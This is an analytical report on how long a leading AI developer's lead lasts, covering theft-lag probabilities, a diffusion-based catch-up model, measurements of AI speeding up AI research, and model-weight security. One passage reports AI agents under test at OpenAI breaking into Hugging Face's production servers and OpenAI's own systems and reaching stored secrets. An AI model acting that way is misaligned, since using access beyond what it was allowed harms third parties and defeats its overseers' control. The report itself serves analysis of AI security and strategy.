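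Training a new leading model also takes about three months, according to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. At that pace, a six-month window has room for only two generations trained from scratch. A company can improve a finished model much faster, and it can also use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making the next model better. When Forethought added this trade-off to its growth model, the chance of three years' progress within four months stayed at 41%. Even so, these calculations assume smooth doublings, which hide the delay between generations, and a theft during that delay would leave the leader with less progress than the formula predicts.

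### A temporary burst could be enough

Most of this economic work is about whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in compute or human labour. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of AI ability, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest the gain has been about 9% per point so far, although it seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, and there is no public data on one important input, how much compute companies use to run AI systems as researchers.

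Even if acceleration doesn't last, a leader with a six-month window might finish a valuable project before it ends. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of AI development than others, which would produce what they call growth spurts. Suppose two processes each use half of a company's compute, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Progress may be very fast at first, but overall efficiency can never more than double, because the other process still uses as much compute as before.

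*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a threshold above which improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. A company could cross it before anyone notices acceleration, and it could also make rapid progress without crossing it. So neither a leader nor its rival can tell from the current pace alone how much progress the next six months will bring.

The leader's advantage also depends on which capabilities improve during a spurt. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI may become extremely good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result quickly, while improving much more slowly at tasks that are hard to check or lack good data. Years of progress in algorithms could give the leader a much smaller advantage than years of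 progress in engineering or military planning. Kokotajlo's argument also requires three years of general technological progress, which is different from three years of AI progress.

### The slower loops through chips

AI could also improve its own hardware. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion by how much of the supply chain AI has to automate. Each row of the table includes the automation in the rows above it.

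| Explosion | What AI automates | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI software research | About three months | About 50% | 13 factors of ten |
| AI-technology | Research on chips and chip-making | Many months | About 75% | 6 more |
| Full-stack | Building and running chip factories | Years | About 90% | 5 more on Earth |

The chances in the table assume that AI has fully automated the work and that neither regulation nor war interferes. They increase down the table because the hardware loops are stronger. In the past, each doubling of hardware research has produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. Robots that can build chip factories and more robots could keep doubling in number as long as they had the materials.

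The stronger loops are also slower. Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that the factories would need about a year to produce as many chips as already exist. Suppose AI designs a chip that is twice as fast as today's, and every factory switches to it immediately. Six months later, the world would have a third more computing power than if the factories had kept making the old chips. Over so few months, nearly all of the extra progress has to come from software.

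These delays also affect who gains power. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to happen first in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of the chips and algorithms. An explosion that needs better chips would give more influence to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, where much of the chip industry is based. One that needs new factories could favour China and the Gulf states, which have strong industry and looser regulation. If software alone is not enough, a leader would have to keep its advantage for years while it built factories, and a rival with stolen weights could use that time to build its own.

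## Models of theft and catch-up: how far ahead a leader stays when its work leaks

Growth models estimate how much a leader could achieve in a given number of months, but the number of months is an assumed input. The actual length of the lead depends on a rival that may steal the model tomorrow or never, and that meanwhile learns from the leader in slower ways. Simple probability is enough to describe the theft. For the slower leakage, a model published by an economist in November 2026 can be used to calculate how long a follower needs to catch up.

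### Theft as a random event

The easiest assumption is that the chance of a theft is the same in every month until it happens. If the theft lag averages six months, the chance that the weights are still safe after *t* months is

e^(−*t*/6).

That gives about a 61% chance that the model hasn't been stolen after three months, 37% after six and 14% after twelve. Half of all thefts happen within about four months, sooner than the six-month average, because a few very long lags pull the average up. A leader that needs three months to make its lead decisive fails about four times in ten, even though the average lag is twice that long. One that needs a year still succeeds about once in seven, provided the rival doesn't catch up in some other way.

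If the leader knew this rate, going six months without a theft would not change its estimate of the risk over the next six. But nobody knows the rate, so six months without a detected theft is some evidence that security is good, or that a theft went unnoticed.

A constant chance of theft is also unrealistic at the start, since thieves need time to prepare. The table compares three cases, and the first two have the same average lag.

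| Months since the leader had the model | Constant chance, average lag 6 months | 3 months of preparation, then a constant chance, average lag 6 months | Constant chance, average lag 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% safe | 100% safe | 78% safe |
| 6 | 37% safe | 37% safe | 61% safe |
| 12 | 14% safe | 5% safe | 37% safe |

If a leader needs only three months, forcing the thief to spend three months preparing helps more than doubling the average lag would, but it doesn't help a leader that needs a year.

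*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) counts a company as secure against a class of attacker if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal its weights within two months. An attacker who tries again every two months would still have about a 26% chance of succeeding within a year, if each attempt is independent. With an average lag of six months, the chance of getting through two months without a theft is only 72%.

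### A copy goes stale

The capability gap between a leader and a thief depends on the pace of progress as well as the age of the stolen copy, so knowing the theft lag exactly is not enough to determine it. If progress runs ten times faster than before, a copy that is six months old is behind by what would have been five years of progress at the old pace. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development, gives its leading company a tenfold speed-up.

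Five years of progress might still be worth less than it sounds. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that extra compute brings diminishing returns, so models with small budgets will approach the performance of the best. They calculate the returns to raw compute spent on predicting text from a fixed distribution, so their result is a good reason to doubt that a leader can stay far ahead by buying more chips, but a weaker one if the leader's AI is finding new algorithms or learning new kinds of task.

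### One theft or several

A thief can also use the stolen model for AI research. How far the thief stays behind the leader then depends on how fast it can do that research and whether it can steal again.

Suppose the leader advances steadily at ten times the former pace, and in month 6 the thief starts running a copy that is already six months old. The gap is then equal to five years of progress at the former pace. The next table shows how the gap changes over the following year.

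| Thief's research pace | Gap in month 18 after a single theft | Largest gap if another six-month-old copy arrives every six months |
|---|---|---|
| No research | 15 years | 10 years |
| 5 times the former pace | 10 years | 7.5 years |
| 10 times the former pace | 5 years | 5 years |

A thief as fast as the leader follows the same path six months later. It gains nothing from a second theft, because by the time the second copy is running, it has built an equally good model itself. A slower thief keeps falling further behind after a single theft, and each new copy brings it back to five years behind. A lack of chips and know-how makes a slower thief more likely, so repeated theft probably matters a good deal. If the leader were accelerating, each new copy would be further behind the leader than the last, even if it were only six months old.

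With a constant chance of theft and an average lag of six months, there is an 80% chance of at least two thefts in eighteen months. But the leader may tighten its security after the first theft. If the rate of theft stayed the same, the chance of a second theft within a year of the first would be 86%. If the leader could immediately reach Dean's 95% standard, that chance would fall to 26%. Dean expects that a top-priority government effort starting two security levels below the standard would need about twelve months to reach it against the most capable states, so the second theft might well happen before then.

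A leader with weak security can therefore gain very little by hurrying. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project proposes ways to slow AI development. It says racing ahead could mean that China gets superhuman AI right after American companies do. The group thinks the United States might end up with a larger lead at that level if it slowed capability research and rushed to improve security.

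A thief that cannot steal the weights again can still steal ideas. Dean estimates that stealing the most useful recent insights might mean moving one kilobyte a month, compared with two terabytes for a model. He calls this about a millionfold difference, but his figures give a factor of two billion. About a thousand employees at a leading company have broad access to such insights and could probably write them down from memory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that operations less ambitious than stealing weights could also eliminate a substantial part of an actor's lead. These small losses add up to a steady flow, which calculations based on single thefts do not describe well.

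### Gan's model of steady leakage

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long a country that pauses its AI development would stay ahead of one that carries on. In the model, the follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds *a* points of capability a month. Diffusion, the follower's gain from the leader's work, closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap *G* each month. The follower's speed is therefore

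*a* + δ*G*.

Suppose a leader is at 130 points and a follower is at 100, and both gain 5 points a month. The follower is six months behind. If 1 of its 5 monthly points comes from its own research and 4 come from diffusion, δ is 4/30, or about 13% a month.

Now the leader stops. The gap shrinks at the follower's speed, so

d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + δ*G*).

Starting from an initial gap *G*₀, the gap after *t* months is

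*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ)e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ.

The follower has caught up when this reaches zero. Rearranging gives the catch-up time, which Gan writes as *T*\* (a different quantity from the theft lag *T*):

*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* = δ*G*₀/*a*.

The ratio *u* is the follower's rate of progress from diffusion divided by its rate from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. In the example, *u* is 4 and the follower takes twelve months to close a six-month lead. It closes about 21 of the 30 points in the first six months and only 9 in the next six, because it has less left to copy as the gap narrows. By the end, it is advancing at 1 point a month through its own research.

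A leader that keeps going gives the follower more to copy. Both sides then gain 5 points a month, and the follower reaches 130 after six months instead of twelve. The leader is at 160 by then, so the follower is still 30 points behind. But a leader whose plan depends on having the only 130-point model has six months to carry it out, even if nobody steals the weights.

### Where the 80 percent comes from

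Gan applies the formula in the other direction. The lag in months is *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀), and dividing the catch-up time by it leaves only *u*:

*T*\*/lag = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

If the lag is six months and catching up takes twelve, the ratio of catch-up time to lag is 2 and *u* is about 3.9. Diffusion then accounts for *u*/(1 + *u*), or about 80%, of the follower's progress. The share would be 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag. The fuller model, in which compute grows and better AI speeds up research, gives a share of 81%, with diffusion closing 10.6% of the gap each month.

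The 81% is calculated from two estimates by the AI Futures Project, not measured directly. The group estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. It expects catching up to take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. The high diffusion share is therefore largely the group's own view expressed as a number. If China could close a six-month lead in nine months instead of twelve, the share would fall to 58%.

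### How large the lead can get

The same equation shows where the lead settles if the leader continues at a steady speed *v*. The gap grows by *v* each month and shrinks by *a* + δ*G*, so it stops changing when

*G* = (*v* − *a*)/δ.

Dividing by *v* gives the lead in months. The table starts from the example above and keeps the follower's own research at 1 point a month.

| | Gap | Lead in time |
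|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 points | 6 months |
| Share of the gap that leaks each month halves | 60 points | 12 months |
| Leader becomes 10 times as fast | About 370 points | 7.4 months |
| Leader and leakage both become 10 times as fast | About 37 points | About 3 weeks |

The leader's lead in time cannot exceed 1/δ, or seven and a half months in this example, however fast it becomes, but its lead in capability has no upper limit as long as leakage does not speed up too. Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about whether AI would speed up copying as much as invention, and in this example the answer changes the gap tenfold.

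In the extreme case, work leaks instantly and nobody can get ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about competing AI companies, finds that instant leakage also removes much of the reason to race. If all the companies publish their discoveries immediately, they slow to the pace they would choose together.

A leader that slows down on its own loses part of its lead before anyone overtakes it. If the leader in the example halved its original speed, its lead would shrink from 30 points towards 11. But it would stay ahead as long as it moved at least as fast as the follower's own research, because diffusion stops when the gap reaches zero. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an article about companies with little compute, similarly argues that copying other companies' innovations or training on their models' outputs mainly helps a company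 catch up, and that only its own discoveries give it a chance of overtaking.

### More compute for the follower

Two followers that are both six months behind can pose very different threats if one keeps up mainly by copying and the other has enough chips to do nearly as much research as the leader. Gan compares several such followers in the fuller version of the model, which assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress.

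| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Speed of its own research relative to the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| 0% | 1.00 (equal compute) | 4.4 months |

In the top row, the follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. That looks low for China, which 80,000 Hours estimates has about 6% of the American total. If both countries used the same share of their compute for research, then under Gan's assumption Chinese research would be a quarter as fast as American research. That is close to the second row, where catching up takes about nine months instead of twelve.

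More chips also shorten the catch-up time when the capability gap stays the same. Suppose both countries agree to pause and the follower later breaks the agreement in secret. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, even during the pause. A follower that resumes research at once needs twelve months to catch up, but one that waits a year needs 8.6 months, and one that waits two years needs 5.7.

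Governments could slow the follower by protecting the leader's algorithms or limiting the follower's hardware. In Gan's simulations, halving the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months. Halving the diffusion rate adds less than three months because the last part of catching up depends mostly on the follower's own work. The simulations don't include the cost or difficulty of either measure.

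### Overtaken and still first

A follower that overtakes the leader may still lose the race. Gan's capability scale runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader would cover that distance in eighteen months at full speed. In one simulation, the leader pauses at the lower end for 36 months while the follower continues. The follower overtakes the leader after a year, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6.

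The leader covers the whole distance in only 3.6 months because its compute has grown 64-fold during the pause, making its research eight times as fast. Once the follower is in front, it has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed at the same date and capability.

Whether those two years in front gave the follower a decisive advantage depends on what it could do with a temporary lead. Gan's analysis of agreements assumes that the leader loses its strategic position when it is overtaken, perhaps because the follower could use its lead before anyone reached the top. Gan acknowledges that the catch-up equations do not imply this loss, and that the follower's secret advance would not be decisive here if only reaching the top first mattered. For equally matched rivals, Gan tries several lengths for a decisive lead, from zero to eighteen months, without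 estimating which is correct.

Gan's main case also assumes that the first country to reach the top ends the danger from both countries' AI, for example by intervening to defend against it. Under that assumption, the chance of a catastrophe after a 24-month pause by both countries is 7%, compared with 79% if the other country instead continues to the top. The model therefore helps estimate how long a rival needs to catch up, but it doesn't estimate conversion time, the other half of the condition for a decisive lead.

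RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* models one kind of dominance, in which the leader's economy pulls permanently ahead of its rival's. In some simulations, diffusion and the difficulty of moving capital shrink an early lead, while in others feedback turns even a modest lead into extreme dominance. An accompanying newsletter article with the same title reports that reaching dominance through an intelligence explosion took a median of about ten years, and only three in some simulations. Even three years is six times the average theft lag assumed above, so a leader seeking this kind of advantage would probably have to stay ahead through several thefts.

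### Steady leakage and sudden theft

Gan's diffusion rate describes the gradual spread of algorithms and methods, whereas a theft of weights lets the follower catch up all at once. The two can produce the same average gap. Suppose the leader makes no progress and the follower does no research of its own. If leakage continuously closes the remaining gap at a rate of one-sixth a month, 37% of the original gap is left after six months. If the follower instead relies on a theft that comes at random, after six months on average, the expected gap at six months is also 37% of the original.

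But that average combines two outcomes, in which the follower has either the whole gap still to close or, if the stolen copy runs properly, none of it. A leader that needs its full advantage for six months has a 37% chance of keeping it against a thief, and no chance if its work leaks steadily. If it needs only a third of its advantage, steady leakage would leave it enough, but theft would still stop it 63% of the time.

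## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Six months can bring years of progress only if research runs several times faster than it did before AI contributed. By November 2026, there was good evidence that AI was speeding up research at one leading company, Anthropic, and the best estimate was that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. Most other figures come from the companies themselves, and many measure how much work AI does, which is easier to count than how fast the models improve.

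### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much its AI model, Claude, contributes to the company's research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic rated the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" means AL4, at which Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work is at or above AL3, at which Claude can do large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic rated none of it AL5.

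According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Anthropic's AI was grading its own contribution. No outsider is known to have checked the grades. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside it with nearly the same access as employees.

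Even a perfectly accurate index would not measure how fast research is going. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of the researchers' time and now take none. If everything else takes as long as before, the researchers do the same work in 74% of the time, so they are only 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or lower, because people still have to supervise the ones it leads.

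OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This was OpenAI's own assessment. People had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own) completed successfully. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), interpreted the company's results on real research tasks as flat.

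OpenAI's later figures are hard to reconcile with that reading. *Research acceleration*, a November update from OpenAI, estimates that agents working alone completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. These are also internal estimates, and OpenAI says that humans remain central to the research.

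### What researchers say it is worth

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If labour and compute matter equally and can replace each other as easily as Forethought assumes, losing 40% of the staff reduces research effort by 23%, and losing 30% of the compute reduces it by 16%. Agents that make up for such a loss would speed up a fully staffed team by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 1.3. That is much less than the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey earlier in the year, although the two surveys asked different questions.

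Self-reports are weak evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk through automated research. It judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic's staff survey had problems with its sample size and framing, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

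### How fast the models improve

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining performance data for released and unreleased models, along with figures on training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

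A faster pace could have causes other than AI. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Anthropic's new model, Mythos, might owe its abilities to an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not sustain. METR, which saw the compute figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its former level.

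The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress in messier work may be slower. METR also says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of the conclusions but said that explaining what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster. If he is right, a spy who stole that explanation could speed up a rival's research without stealing any weights.

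Anthropic's published position was more cautious. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model in September, the company found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. By early November, it was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, meeting this threshold requires overall progress to be, or look set to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that AI caused the speedup, rather than more compute or other inputs.

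Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because 1.8 times the old pace is close to a doubling, and whether it counts as one depends on the baseline and on how long the pace has to last. The system card is still a reason not to treat METR's central estimate as settled, but it is now hard to read as evidence that AI has had little effect.

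### More code and longer tasks

Some of the most impressive figures are about programming. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to a company report that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If research had sped up as much, six months would now bring four years of progress at the 2024 pace, a far larger speedup than any METR measured.

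Programming is only part of research. Suppose it used to take half of researchers' time, and AI makes it eight times as fast. If each project still needs the same amount of code and thought, it takes 56% as long as before, so the researchers are 1.8 times as fast. Infinitely fast programming would only double their speed. Under these assumptions, the amount of code would also less than double, so an eightfold increase in code means that people now write more of it for each result. They may be testing ideas that they would once have rejected after some thought, or producing code that contributes little. Kwa, a researcher at METR, also argues that the extra code overstates the gain in research, although some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis.

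Faster programming also creates new delays. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. Letting AI review the code could remove that delay, but running experiments and deciding what to try next would still take time.

Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI completes half the time, is also easy to mistake for acceleration. A horizon that doubles every four months grows from one hour to eight in a year and to 64 in two, but its growth rate is constant. Only a shorter doubling time would indicate acceleration, and even that could reflect better performance on tidy tasks that a computer can score. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex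 debugging.

### Tests outside the companies

Independent researchers have also tested AI agents on actual research. One test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder reports that METR asked six AI models to improve on the record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000, and that they made only small contributions. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people had needed about $2,500 worth of work for each percentage point of improvement. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because they started after people had found many of the easier improvements.

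*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can quickly gather the fruit within its reach, but running it for longer does not help it reach the higher branches. On this view, each new model brings a burst of improvements and then stalls until people or a better model can continue the work. Such bursts could still add up to rapid progress if better models arrived often enough.

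In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested less well-defined work. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. The team repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models may do better. Still, the result fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

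These failures are compatible with a doubling of the pace. An agent that cannot produce a good paper alone can still save a good researcher weeks of work, and Anthropic's gains came from people and AI working together. But the failures make it less likely that a company could soon replace its researchers with AI, which Forethought's forecast of an eightfold speed-up in software progress assumes.

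### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. From this condition they derive their threshold, a 15% increase in research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

- **The return on research.** Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability, has roughly tripled each year. Research effort has also roughly tripled, so a 1% increase in effort has gone with about a 1% increase in efficiency, a return of 1.
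- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Across past models, 1% more compute has gone with about 0.065 more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that 1% more efficiency does the same, which makes this quantity 6.5.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. Nobody has measured it directly.

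The unknown quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. At that level, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability just enough to increase research effort by 1%, which produces another 1% gain in efficiency.

To see how close AI is to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which scores 16 points lower. They assume AI gave engineers no speed-up at the start of that period, and for the end they use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported more recently. A fourfold gain over 16 points gives their figure of 9% per point. Reaching the 15% threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain. They think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2% to 4% per point.

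The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate behind it. In one study the economists cite, algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. That rate would more than double the return on research and lower the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would exceed it. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold is higher. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

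### What the measured pace is worth in six months

The table shows how much progress a leader would make at several speeds in the six months before its model is stolen. The last column assumes, as Forethought does, that software and compute have contributed equally to past progress. It also assumes that compute keeps growing as before, so all of the acceleration has to come from software.

| Overall pace compared with before | Progress in six months, at the earlier pace | Speed-up in software needed |
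|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 7 months | 1.2 times |
| 1.4 times | 8 months | 1.8 times |
| 2 times | 1 year | 3 times |
| 2.9 times | 17 months | 4.8 times |
| 6 times | 3 years | 11 times |
| 20 times | 10 years | 39 times |

The first four rows cover METR's estimates. At the central estimate, a thief with a six-month-old copy would be only a year behind, measured at the earlier pace of progress. That lead is commercially valuable but far short of the thirty years of general technological progress in Kokotajlo's argument, which would require all the relevant technologies to advance sixty times as fast. The window more plausibly starts to matter at a sixfold pace, which would fit three years of AI progress into six months. The software speed-up needed for that pace is within Forethought's range of 2 to 32 for fully automated research.

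How soon the pace could reach that level depends on whether the acceleration compounds. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra writes that simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year if each gain in speed led to another. For example, if the pace took twelve months to double and each further doubling needed the same amount of progress, the next doubling would take six months, because research would be twice as fast, and the one after that would take three. The pace would pass six times its original level about eight months after the first doubling.

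On this path, a leader with a new model today would make about 17 months' worth of progress in the next six months, compared with 12 months' worth at a steady doubled pace. A leader that got its model six months from now would make nearly three years' worth in its first four and a half months. The same delay before a rival steals the model could therefore be harmless to the rival one year and dangerous the next. But the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues does not yet support assuming that the doublings will continue, and a company makes no such gains while it pauses training, as OpenAI did with some of its models in 2026.

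## Observed theft, distillation and catch-up times

We have little direct evidence of how long a rival would need to steal a leading model, because neither thieves nor victims have much reason to announce a theft. Catching up without theft is easier to observe. In 2026, the best Chinese models matched American ones about four to eight months after the American models were released, apparently without copying the weights. Delaying a theft by a year therefore does little for a leader that releases its models promptly, though it could do much more for one that keeps its best model to itself.

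### How well companies guard their weights

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights defines five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker. A company has reached a level if it could probably stop attackers of that class.

| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and the company's own insiders |
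| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Operations that those agencies treat as a top priority |

RAND identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and estimated which attackers could use each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.

Companies do not publish their security levels, as the speaker points out in *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that AI companies were generally believed to be at the second or third level, so this is still only an informed guess. Level 5 remains a goal, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to write down what it requires, against attackers whose expertise may be years ahead of anything public. An essay from IFP, an American think tank,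 proposes a national sprint to reach Level 5.

None of this gives a theft lag in months. If the companies are at level 3, a leading state that made their weights a top priority could probably get them, but the delay would depend on when it decided to try and how much access it already had. A state that had quietly broken into a company years ago might be able to copy each new model within days, while one with other priorities might take years.

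### Known cases

The best-documented case of AI espionage concerns Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. American prosecutors charged him in 2024 with taking confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. He had started uploading the files to a personal account in May 2022, but Google did not discover most of the uploads until the end of 2023. The files would help someone build a system for training models, but they did not include a finished model.

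The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from staff discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI kept its models. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but not the public.

Weights have also leaked. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Because Meta had already shared the weights outside the company, the leak is weak evidence of how hard it is to steal closely guarded weights.

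In a more recent breach, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, which in computing usually means passwords and access keys. No one has reported that a rival benefited, but OpenAI's internal barriers could not contain software that was already running behind them.

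None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a leading company's best model by a rival, but that is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice. Google took more than a year and a half to find Ding's first uploads. A victim that notices may keep quiet, as OpenAI did. A government that stole a model would want to keep the theft secret so that it could steal the next one, and a government that detected the theft may not want to reveal how.

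Public models provide a little evidence of whether models have been stolen. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and an American company would probably recognise a close copy of its own. But a thief could still run a stolen model in secret, or use it to train a different one.

### What lengthens or shortens the theft lag

Model weights are so large that limiting outgoing data can slow their theft. If a company limits unexplained outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte model, the size Dean assumes, takes 23 days. At a tenth of that rate, it takes nearly eight months. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to restrict outgoing data in this way. The restriction does not stop someone from carrying out a drive, so companies also have to control who can enter the data centre and who can handle the weights.

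The number of copies also affects the risk of theft. The speaker in *Security* notes that some companies still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, although he expects them to increasingly confine the weights to data centres. A company that sells access to a model usually has to run copies in several places, but it can keep a model in one place if only its own researchers use it.

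Insiders can shorten the lag sharply, because they start with access that an outsider might need months to gain. Vetting employees and requiring more than one person to approve access would make insider theft harder. At the top levels of security, companies may need a government's help with vetting and counterintelligence. AI could speed up the work of attackers or defenders by finding weaknesses to exploit or repair.

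### What each kind of theft transfers

Stolen weights give the thief a finished model but little of the know-how to train the next one, while stolen methods reduce the compute needed for all its future training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a follower that acquired two years' worth of methods it lacked could reach the same performance with an eighth of the compute, though it would still need months to train the model.

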